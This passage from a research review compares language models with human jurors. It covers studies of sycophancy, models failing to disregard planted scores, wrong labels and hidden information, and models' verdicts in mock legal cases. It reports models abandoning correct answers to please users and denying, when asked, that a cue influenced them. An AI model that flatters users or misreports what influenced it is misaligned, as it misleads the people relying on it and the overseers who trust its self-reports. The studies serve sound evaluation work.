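Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is instead mostly ordinary updating on the context, taken too far. If so, claims from any source should move a model, more reliable sources should move it further, and a model never trained on human ratings should respond in a similar way. The two explanations are compatible, since approval training could amplify a tendency that was already there, but it is unclear how much of the behaviour each one accounts for.

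### Changing who makes the claim

To compare the explanations, Shapira and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on questions from MMLU-Pro. They chose questions that each model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied only its source. The user might say "I believe the answer is B", or report the opinion of a friend, a professor who teaches the subject, a standard textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned B. The models had to reply with a single letter.

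Every type of source led models to give up correct answers. Experts, reference works and tools did so far more often than the user did. When the user reported that a tool had returned B, most models adopted that answer almost as often as when the tool returned it directly. The user had more influence than a friend or another person with no stated expertise. That difference fits the approval explanation, although a friend's opinion reported secondhand may also be weaker evidence.

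In a further experiment, the prompt described an independent source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as its stated accuracy rose, as the updating explanation predicts. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so even the 20% source does better than chance. If a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, its claim provides 3.5 decibans of evidence at 20% accuracy, 9.5 at 50% and 19 at 90%.

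A model should therefore adopt the 90% source's answer unless it considers its own answer more than 81 times as likely. Many of the switches to this source's answer may have been justified, even though that answer was always wrong. The true weights are probably lower, because the experimenters had the source endorse whichever wrong option another model found most plausible, and an endorsement is weaker evidence when the option is a tempting mistake than when it is an unusual one. The experiment shows that the models give more weight to more reliable sources, but it doesn't establish that they give them the right amount.

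Shapira and colleagues also put the user in conflict with another source. In one prompt, a university professor endorses one wrong option and the user believes another. The researchers ran each pair again with the options swapped, so that an option's plausibility could not decide the result. When the models abandoned their own answers, they favored the more trustworthy source's option over the user's, often by a large margin. If their main tendency were to please the user, they would have favored the user's option.

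### Whether the user will see the answer

The approval explanation also predicts that a model will agree with the user less when the user cannot see its reply. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

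The researchers checked whether the models had ignored the information about who would see the answer. They asked the models who would receive it, and they added a separate choice between two rewards. One option earned points only if the user received the answer, while the other earned a fixed number regardless. In some versions the better choice depended on the audience, which let the researchers verify that the models could use this information when it mattered.

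This is good evidence against the idea that the models deliberately flatter a user who is watching. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement left over from approval training, because a habit can persist when nobody is there to reward it. Telling the models in both conditions that only correctness counted may also have reduced any difference between the conditions.

### Wishes, distress and requests for reassurance

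Some results fit the approval explanation better. A user is as likely to hope the answer is B when it is false as when it is true. That hope therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and updating on it cannot justify changing an answer. Shapira and colleagues tested two small open models with lines such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." Llama 3.1 8B gave in on 57.7% of the questions, almost exactly as often as when the user stated a belief or a doubt. Qwen2.5 7B gave in on 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for beliefs and doubts.

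In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found similar effects when they asked nine open models about users' personal conflicts, moral dilemmas and unsupported opinions. They kept the situation the same and changed how the user presented it. The models were often more likely to side with users who asked for validation or expressed distress. They tended to agree less when users invited the opposite view or asked for an independent judgment.

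A user's distress may be a good reason for a gentler tone, but it does not show that the user behaved well. Sycophancy about personal conduct may have different causes from sycophancy about facts. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a small set of weights that supported deference on factual questions, sycophancy about personal conduct did not consistently decline.

### The effect of merely mentioning an answer

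Neither explanation accounts for all of a cue's influence, because just naming an option shifts a model's preference towards it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, with sentences that endorse B. It measured how far each sentence reduced the model's preference for its own answer over B, in log-odds. On MMLU, a broad exam, the bare mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest sentence, "I insist the answer is B."

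The models moved toward the option a stranger named even when he was described as someone "who gets these things wrong almost every time." If that description is accurate, his endorsement is evidence against the option, so a model that weighed it properly would move away from it. This is a particularly clear case of misleading salience, because a generous estimate of the stranger's reliability cannot explain the error.

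Blandfort and colleagues separated the effect of a cue's meaning from the effect of merely mentioning a group by matching cues with irrelevant sentences of similar form. They described emergencies in which the model could save only one of two groups, such as rich people or poor people. One cue mentioned a survey in which people had preferred to save a given group, and its irrelevant counterpart mentioned a survey about that group's taste for jazz. Another cue began "It would make me really happy if you favored" and named a group, and its counterpart expressed the hope that the group preferred the colour purple.

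In most cases the relevant cues had at least roughly twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. The emotional appeal moved DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning by an average of 12.9 decibans, while the remark about purple moved it by 3.1. Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning was the exception. The preference survey moved it by 7.1 decibans, while the irrelevant jazz survey moved it by 12.8. When the researchers told this model to think step by step, both effects shrank, and the preference survey then had a much larger effect than the jazz survey.

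The relevant cues, which Blandfort and colleagues call "informative", are not necessarily good evidence. A user's happiness has no obvious bearing on whom to save in an emergency. The comparison shows that models respond to a sentence's meaning as well as its words, which is compatible with either explanation of sycophancy.

They also tested every cue in both directions and found that some backfired. In the emergencies, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, and for GPT-5.2 without reasoning the figure was 75%. In a follow-up question, they asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the backfire cases on the emergencies and the bias questions, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. A model's own account of what influenced it is therefore unreliable, and its behaviour across many trials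 is what needs checking.

In the emergencies, reasoning cut the effect of role-play, emotional appeals and users' stated preferences by an average of 65%, but it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples that favoured one group. In their reasoning traces, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. This fits the updating explanation, since the models discounted pressure but used the examples as evidence of what the task required.

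### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

Base models have only learned to predict text and have never received ratings from users, so if they also follow cues, approval cannot be the whole cause. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at first found that base models seldom follow cues. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 11 questions, while the finished assistant did so on about 5,950. Three of the other four model families showed the same pattern, and the researchers concluded that later training largely shapes how susceptible a model is to cues.

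Three of the same researchers then found a problem with this comparison. A model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, and most base models rarely answer correctly in the chat format that assistants use. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, base models often followed cues when the same questions appeared as plain text. On questions that both the base model and its assistant version answered correctly in plain text, later training significantly reduced the flip rate in four of six families. It raised the rate in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, though this increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote.

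They also found that a base model needs very little training to follow cues in the chat format. After training on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, with no cues in them, Llama 3.1 8B followed cues at least as much as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code had about the same effect. They also compared versions of two families of open models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check scored the answers. The cues' effect grew in 12 of 13 tests. Neither the 200 examples nor the final stage rewarded a model for pleasing a human rater, but developers had already used preference training on the models in these two families, so training for human approval may still have contributed.

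Yao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about base models by following five families through 13 saved versions. They compared pairs of sentences, such as a professor's endorsement and an unreliable stranger's. In 196 of 200 cases, the sentence with more influence on the base model also had more influence on its finished version. Base models therefore already give some sources more weight than others, but the differences are small. A professor or the user had only about 4 decibans more influence than a bare mention in the base models, compared with 9 to 17 decibans more in the finished versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

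Later training also made the models much more confident in their own answers. This makes the usual count of flipped answers harder to interpret, because a confident model can flip less often than its base version while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Yao and colleagues therefore compared questions on which the models had been about equally sure.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, especially the ones they held firmly. Models with later training often gave up weakly held answers, and they abandoned between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, models with later training followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew. When it came after they had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%.

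Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a user who has seen the model's answer and still disagrees may have a reason. But the same evidence should overturn weakly held answers more often than firm ones, and the finished versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of even their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and it looks much more like a learned habit of deferring to the user than like updating on evidence. It did not depend on preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it.

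The evidence from these small models supports the updating explanation for claims that come with a question, but it supports a habit learned in later training as the explanation for objections that follow an answer. Yao and colleagues did not test models that reason before they answer, so this division may not hold for those models.

### Resistance to users and to reliable sources

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to update, models that resist users should also tend to resist better sources. Consistent with this, Opus 5 followed both the user and trustworthy sources far less often than Sonnet 5 did. Shapira and colleagues found the same relationship across all four commercial models and two open ones.

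Differences in confidence could produce this correlation, since a model that is surer of its answers will resist everyone. The researchers therefore also compared the same model under different instructions. One prompt told it to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. Another told it to treat those claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Both prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also followed trustworthy sources less often. Across the methods the researchers tried, the drop in following users and the drop in following trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

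The prompts had other drawbacks. The milder one cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in to the user from 57.4% to 21.8%, but its accuracy on MMLU, whose questions contained no user opinions, fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5 7B gave in almost as often as before, and its accuracy fell by about ten points.

This does not prove that resisting users must make a model less open to evidence. Yao and colleagues tested models for three properties: keeping a firm answer when a user merely objects, giving a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and yielding less when the answer was firmer. No model had all three, but each property appeared in at least one model, and nothing in the results suggests that they conflict.

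## Whether models can disregard what they are told to disregard

The three-group design of the juror experiments works even better on models, because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question thousands of times, with and without the material. If an instruction to disregard the material works, the model should answer as it does when the material is absent.

### An earlier score in the prompt

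Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the grader's prompt may still contain a score from an earlier round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether such a score affects the new grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. A second added a note that the text was a revision, and a third also added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

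The models made 192,000 attempts, of which 185,271 produced a usable score. Seven of the eight models graded lower when given the earlier score than when given no note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1, about a quarter of a point for three other models, and under 0.1 for two more. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

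The graders were not told that the earlier score was random, and a genuine one would be some evidence of quality. But a grader that used the score as evidence should give a text a lower grade after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average grade of 5.00 with no note and 4.36 with an earlier score, and the value of that score made almost no difference. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27.

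Kapetanovic and colleagues used that summary to test two instructions as remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was to analyse each criterion separately before grading, and the second was to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Added instruction | Grade without earlier score | Grade with earlier score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
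| Warning to disregard | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning did not reduce the total effect, and step-by-step analysis made it 48% larger. With the warning, the new grade no longer depended on the value of the earlier score, but the presence of a score lowered the grade about as much as before. GPT-4.1 gave higher grades in general with the warning, and the increase was slightly larger when the prompt had no earlier score. A developer who tested the warning only on prompts with earlier scores would have seen the average grade rise from 3.817 to 4.043, and might have wrongly concluded that the warning removed half the bias.

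The warning did better on data from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had sorted 441 messages into three classes, and an older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when the prompt included it, so the wrong label cut corrections by 48%. For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers planted a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of its 167 correct judgments (10.2%) changed to the planted label.

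With the warning, accuracy on those 219 messages was 74.4% with or without the planted label, though the label still flipped 7 of 163 correct judgments. Step-by-step analysis gave no clear improvement. With it, adding the label lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6% and flipped 20 of 149 correct judgments. Even with the warning, the wrong label reduced the correction rate on the classifier's own errors from 29.7% to 22.5%.

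The label in these tests was always wrong, as in many tests of sycophancy. A classifier that is right half the time on a three-way choice provides about 3 decibans of evidence, by the formula for a source of known reliability. A model with no instructions could reasonably follow the label in a close case, but once the model is told to disregard it, any remaining shift is a failure.

### Answering as if one did not know

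Telling a model to disregard information can also move it further from the answer it would have given without that information. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and wrote a blind version of each decision that mentioned neither. The table shows how far, on average, each model's odds of "yes" were from its odds on the blind version, converted to decibans.

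| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| Do not discriminate | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| Ignore race and gender | 10.8 | 20.2 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 23.7 | 40.1 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between racial groups and between men and women. But they also changed the answers for everyone, often towards "yes", which moved them further from the answers the model gives when it isn't told race or gender. Part of this shift may come from the added wording itself rather than from race or gender. Either way, the result is worse for a developer who wants the decision the model would have made without that information.

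Models can also comply by avoiding the material. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and a tool that supposedly reset their "processing state" but did nothing. The models rated their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step, and their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used the tool. When the prompt told them to treat the tool's language as cosmetic and rate only their progress, the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell significantly. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool under this instruction, so its ratings do not show whether it would have disregarded the language.

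### "Do not mention X"

Many developers' rules forbid a topic by naming it, and the white bear experiment on students suggests that this could backfire. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts that introduced a topic, told them not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability the models assigned to the forbidden word. They report a rebound immediately after the instruction. It was strongest with filler about the topic, weaker with grammatical but nearly empty filler, and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

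Their measure of rebound makes the result hard to interpret. It compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest filler, not with its probability after a prompt that lacks the instruction. Models tend to repeat words they have just read, so some of the rise might also have appeared after an instruction to mention the word. A higher probability also does not mean the model would write the word.

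In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment, without mentioning a related concept, such as a white bear. The model never used the forbidden words. With no instruction about the concept, it used them in 10% of its texts, and when told to include the concept, it did so in 48%.

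The texts were nevertheless slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without the instruction. For example, models told to avoid self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The similarity score was 0.012 higher, a standardized effect of 0.23, which researchers conventionally call small. An instruction that described the concept without naming it had about the same effect (0.012, or 0.19 standardized).

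Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the model's internal activity. The signal was generally strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt forbade it, and much weaker when the prompt did not mention it. If forbidding a concept had the same effect as it does in people, the signal should have been strongest when the prompt forbade it. Sklansky's objection about jurors also applies to models, because a model has to represent a rule to follow it. A trace of the forbidden concept is therefore a failure only if it changes the output, and the measured change was small.

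### Characters who know too much

Role-play tests more directly whether a model can have information without using it. A game may give a model a full description of a scene and ask it to speak as a character who has heard only part of what happened. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 such scenes. In one, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang counts how often replies contain the fact from their own scene and subtracts how often they contain the fact from the twin scene, so that lucky guesses cancel out.

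Eleven open models used speech that the character could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech the character could not hear at a rate 72 points above. When Zhang asked separately whether the character understood the speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but they used the speech just as often in the scenes where they answered correctly.

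Commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about one point of guessing, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below ten points. These models used the speech about 99% of the time when the character could understand or hear it, so they did not do well simply by never using it. When the scene listed only the languages the character knew, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked at 26 points, but more reasoning reduced this to 3. Reasoning made little difference for most open models.

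Whether a model keeps a secret can depend on incidental formatting. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data. Changing the layout, character description, system prompt and question together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that keeps a secret in one format will keep it in another.

### What warnings cost

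A warning can also make a model disregard good evidence. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used a game with two urns. One holds mostly red chips, and the other holds mostly blue ones in the same proportion. The model sees a chip drawn from one of the urns, hears another participant report the colour of a second chip from the same urn, and judges which urn it is. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate this figure. An estimate of 50% means treating the report as uninformative.

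If a share *p* of the chips in the red urn are red and the reporter is truthful with probability *q*, a report of "red" has this likelihood ratio in favour of the red urn:

[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

With 75% red chips and a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.65 to 0.35, or 2.7 decibans, compared with 4.8 for a chip the model sees directly.

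Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the reporter. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna set the reliability at exactly 50%, which gives the report no weight, for 34% of reporters described as Black and 13% of those described as white. Adding a true warning, "Their reports are not always accurate," raised these rates to 72% and 37%. When the model gave a report some weight, its average reliability estimate fell only from 83% to 77%, so the warning mostly led it to discard reports instead of discounting them. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, the model discarded between 63% and 93% of reports in every group, including the group with no description.

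A stranger's lack of a track record could justify an estimate of 50%, much as Lempert allows a court to exclude evidence of unknown relevance, but it does not explain why the rate depended on race when the reports were identical. Claude Opus 5, however, never chose 50% for a stranger in 1,320 sessions without the warning.

Feedback worked better than instructions. In a twelve-round version, each estimate scored 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which was 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 50% always scores 0.75, while 80% scores an average of 0.84 with this reporter. When Luna never learned which reports were true, it stayed at the safe estimate of 50%. When it learned after each round whether the report was true, its average estimate rose from 51% to 76%.

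In a test of document checking, a warning restored both correct judgments and mistakes. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The models saw summaries of an older and a newer standard, and sometimes a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed those replaced standards as in force. They also included 48 correct answers citing standards that had been updated but not replaced.

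| Model | Replaced standards caught, of 24: texts only | With faulty record | With record and warning | False alarms, of 48: texts only | With faulty record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The warning said truthfully that the record was incomplete, but an incomplete record is still evidence. If it omits half of all replacements, it lists every current standard and half of the replaced ones as in force, so an "in force" listing favors the standard being current by a likelihood ratio of 2, or 3 decibans. A model that weighed the record this way would raise more false alarms than before the warning but should raise fewer than with no record. Gemini and GPT-5.5 raised about as many as they had with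 no record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two, though the counts are small and only one wording of the warning was tested.

### Which parallels with people are measured

The closest measured parallel between jurors and models is that material still influences both after they are told to disregard it. Researchers found this in each case by comparing them with a group that never saw the material. These studies did not test people and models on the same cases, so they don't show which are worse at disregarding it.

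The parallel with anchoring is only partial. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 guessed that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed a high earlier score, so we don't know whether one would have raised the grades. Anchoring also depends on which number people see, and the number hardly mattered in their creative writing test.

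Jurors disregarded a tape more readily when the judge gave them a reason to think it was worthless. Shah and colleagues' warning fits this pattern, because it was about a real defect in the record and worked better than simply ordering the model to ignore earlier scores. This is still only an analogy until someone tests different reasons on the same task with everything else unchanged.

People struggle to set aside what they know when they judge someone who knows less, which psychologists call the "curse of knowledge". Zhang measured a similar failure in models but suspects a different cause, which is that novels often translate foreign speech for the reader, so models have learned to continue scenes from an all-seeing position. The open models leaked almost as much when they wrote the line in the role of the scene's author, which fits this explanation. None of these experiments tests whether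 models show anything like reactance in jurors.

### Removing the material first

The simplest remedy is to delete the material before the model answers. In 2023, *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* proposed having the model do this itself. The model first rewrites its context without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the rewritten version alone.

Information that a model is meant to disregard has to be absent from its context when it answers. Christian and Mazor showed their models the full version of each decision and then a blind version in the same conversation, and told them to consider only the blind one. GPT-4.1's answers were 31.5 decibans from those it gave when it saw only the blind version, almost twice as far as with no instruction. When the researchers instead gave the models the answer of a separate copy that had seen only a blinded prompt, the models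 mostly adopted it, though they sometimes knowingly overrode it in the user's favour.

Before irrelevant information can be removed, something has to judge what is irrelevant, and a model that does this can remove too little or too much. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write the prompt for its blind copy. It never stated the person's race or gender, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts. Zhang asked models to filter scenes down to what the character could perceive. They also removed things the character was allowed to know, and the use of permitted private messages fell by 41 percentage points. Qwen3.8 27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character could speak Japanese.

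Deletion works well when a program can identify what to remove. Zhang's scenes recorded what each character could perceive, so ordinary software could replace every hidden event with whatever the character would have noticed. This cut the open models' leak from 61 points to zero without reducing their use of permitted facts. An earlier grade in a labelled field is just as easy to delete, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend deleting it where the workflow allows. A user's guess or a web page of uncertain quality has no such label, and deleting it also removes any evidence it contains.

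A filter also cannot remove what a model learned in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, some of them from before the models' training data ended. Prompting the models to use only knowledge from before a given date did not reproduce the forecasts of a model that had not learned the outcomes.

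## How models decide mock cases with sympathetic or prejudicial details

A case file may include details about the defendant's character that have no bearing on the legal question. Researchers have given models mock cases with such details to see whether the models' verdicts shift as people's do.

### A war-crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Yugoslav army, supplied Bosnian Serb forces during the wars of the 1990s. In 2011 an international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes against Muslim civilians. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he specifically directed his support towards those crimes.

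The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn turned this case into an experiment. They asked 31 U.S. federal judges to decide, alone and within an hour, whether to affirm or reverse an officer's conviction. Each judge received the agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision as precedent. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with language models.

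The officer and the precedent varied among the judges. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent either treated specific direction as necessary for guilt, which favoured reversing the conviction, or treated it as unnecessary, which favoured affirming. The precedent was relevant to the legal question, though judges were free to depart from it. The officer's attitude after the war was irrelevant unless a judge took remorse as a sign that he had lacked criminal intent, and none of the judges gave that reason.

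Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students. Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, running each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
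| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges affirmed the unsympathetic officer's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic officer's 56% of the time. Students and GPT-4o followed the precedent much more closely, and neither showed a significant effect of sympathy. Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism, in which legal materials alone decide the case. Legal realism holds that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences.

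The evidence about the judges is thin. Nearly all of their sympathy effect comes from the files in which the precedent favoured affirming, and only about ten judges had such a file with the sympathetic officer. The two officers also differed in nationality, so the judges may have reacted to that as well as to remorse. In a later experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, 61 judges had to choose which state's law governed damages after a car accident, and neither the law nor sympathy for the parties detectably influenced them. The models that Posner and Saran tested on that case mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy.

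GPT-4o affirmed the sympathetic officer's conviction six percentage points more often than the other officer's. With 50 runs for each officer, the 95% range for this difference extends from about 7 points less often to 19 points more often. This rules out an effect as large as the one in the judges, who affirmed the sympathetic officer's conviction 37 points less often, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. The runs all came from one model, so they don't measure how much different models would disagree.

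Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Its influence on the judges appeared only when Spamann and Klöhn compared their votes. GPT-4o and the students reached similar verdicts but explained them quite differently. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations and never discussed policy, while 63% of the students discussed policy.

### Prompting the model to decide like the judges

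Posner and Saran tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges'. First they asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would affirm. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so neither sympathy nor precedent changed its prediction much.

They then told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. Its explanations now mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse for his conduct. Sympathy still had no significant effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared. The average gap between the model's rates and the judges' fell from 21 points to 18, but only because precedent no longer affected the model's decisions.

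Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who ate one of their companions. They asked it to predict how each judge would decide the sympathetic officer's appeal when the precedent favoured affirming. GPT-4o predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal, it affirmed every time. As a legal realist, it cited the realities of modern warfare to justify the rule it was already applying.

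GPT-4o showed a significant sympathy effect under only one prompt, which asked it to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. It then agreed with the conviction more often when the officer was sympathetic. Posner and Saran say this made the model more like a human judge, but the effect they describe runs in the opposite direction from the judges'. Asking the model to imagine itself as a participant in a social science experiment did not change its original behaviour.

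### Later models

Posner and Saran repeated the original test with newer models. Some still needed summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, as GPT-4o had, and none of these showed a sympathy effect. Four could read the full documents. The table shows their results at two values of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| Model | Sympathy effect at 0.7 | Sympathy effect at 1.0 |
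|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reversed | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | Same direction as judges | Same direction as judges |
| GPT-4.1 | None | Same direction as judges |

Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed subtle cues about the defendant. This is unlikely, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Differences between the models are a simpler explanation. A better test would compare one model's decisions on the full documents with its decisions on the summarized ones.

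Twelve of the fourteen additional runs were closer to the students than to the judges, but some were not very close to either group. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 points and from the judges' by about 60. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably much stricter about precedent than the students.

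### Race, status and accusations in a mock trial

Other experiments have found that legally irrelevant facts do change models' decisions. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock sexual-assault trial that Fraser and colleagues had given to human participants in 2023. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read an eight-page transcript and gave 2,304 verdicts. Versions of the transcript differed in the defendant's race (Black or white), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and how long the alleged victim had waited to report the assault (5, 20 or 35 years).

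The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a white defendant as for a Black one, a difference of 2 decibans. They were 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper, a difference of 1 deciban. Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds by 18 (12.6 decibans), and a delay of 5 years instead of 35 multiplied them by 1.6. The human participants had also been harsher towards white defendants and those with several accusers, but the defendant's status and the delay had no robust effect on their judgments.

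Independent accusations from five people are real evidence of guilt, because five people are more likely to accuse a guilty man than an innocent one. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the response to several accusers a logical fallacy, though the law often restricts such evidence as prejudicial. A long delay can also be relevant, because it can make a memory less reliable. The effects of race and occupation are the clearest errors in this experiment, and both were small.

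The models also applied a stricter standard of proof than people did. They put the probability of guilt at 64% on average, compared with 59% for the human participants, but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49%. A researcher who compared only conviction rates would have wrongly concluded that the models found the evidence weaker.

### Emotional statements and jurors with a background

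*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested how a defendant's statement affects models' verdicts, using JuryBench, a set of 500 invented and deliberately controversial criminal cases. Twenty models each played 12 jurors with different occupations, life histories and political views. They decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant asked for understanding, offered a justification or expressed remorse. A legal expert ranked the possible verdicts by severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

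The verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. When it changed, the statement often made it more severe. Average severity rose for 15 of the 20 models, by as much as 0.59 points for Qwen3, and fell by 0.55 points for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.5, statements lowered severity in 8.8% of comparisons and raised it in 9.0%. Random variation between runs could explain much of this nearly even split.

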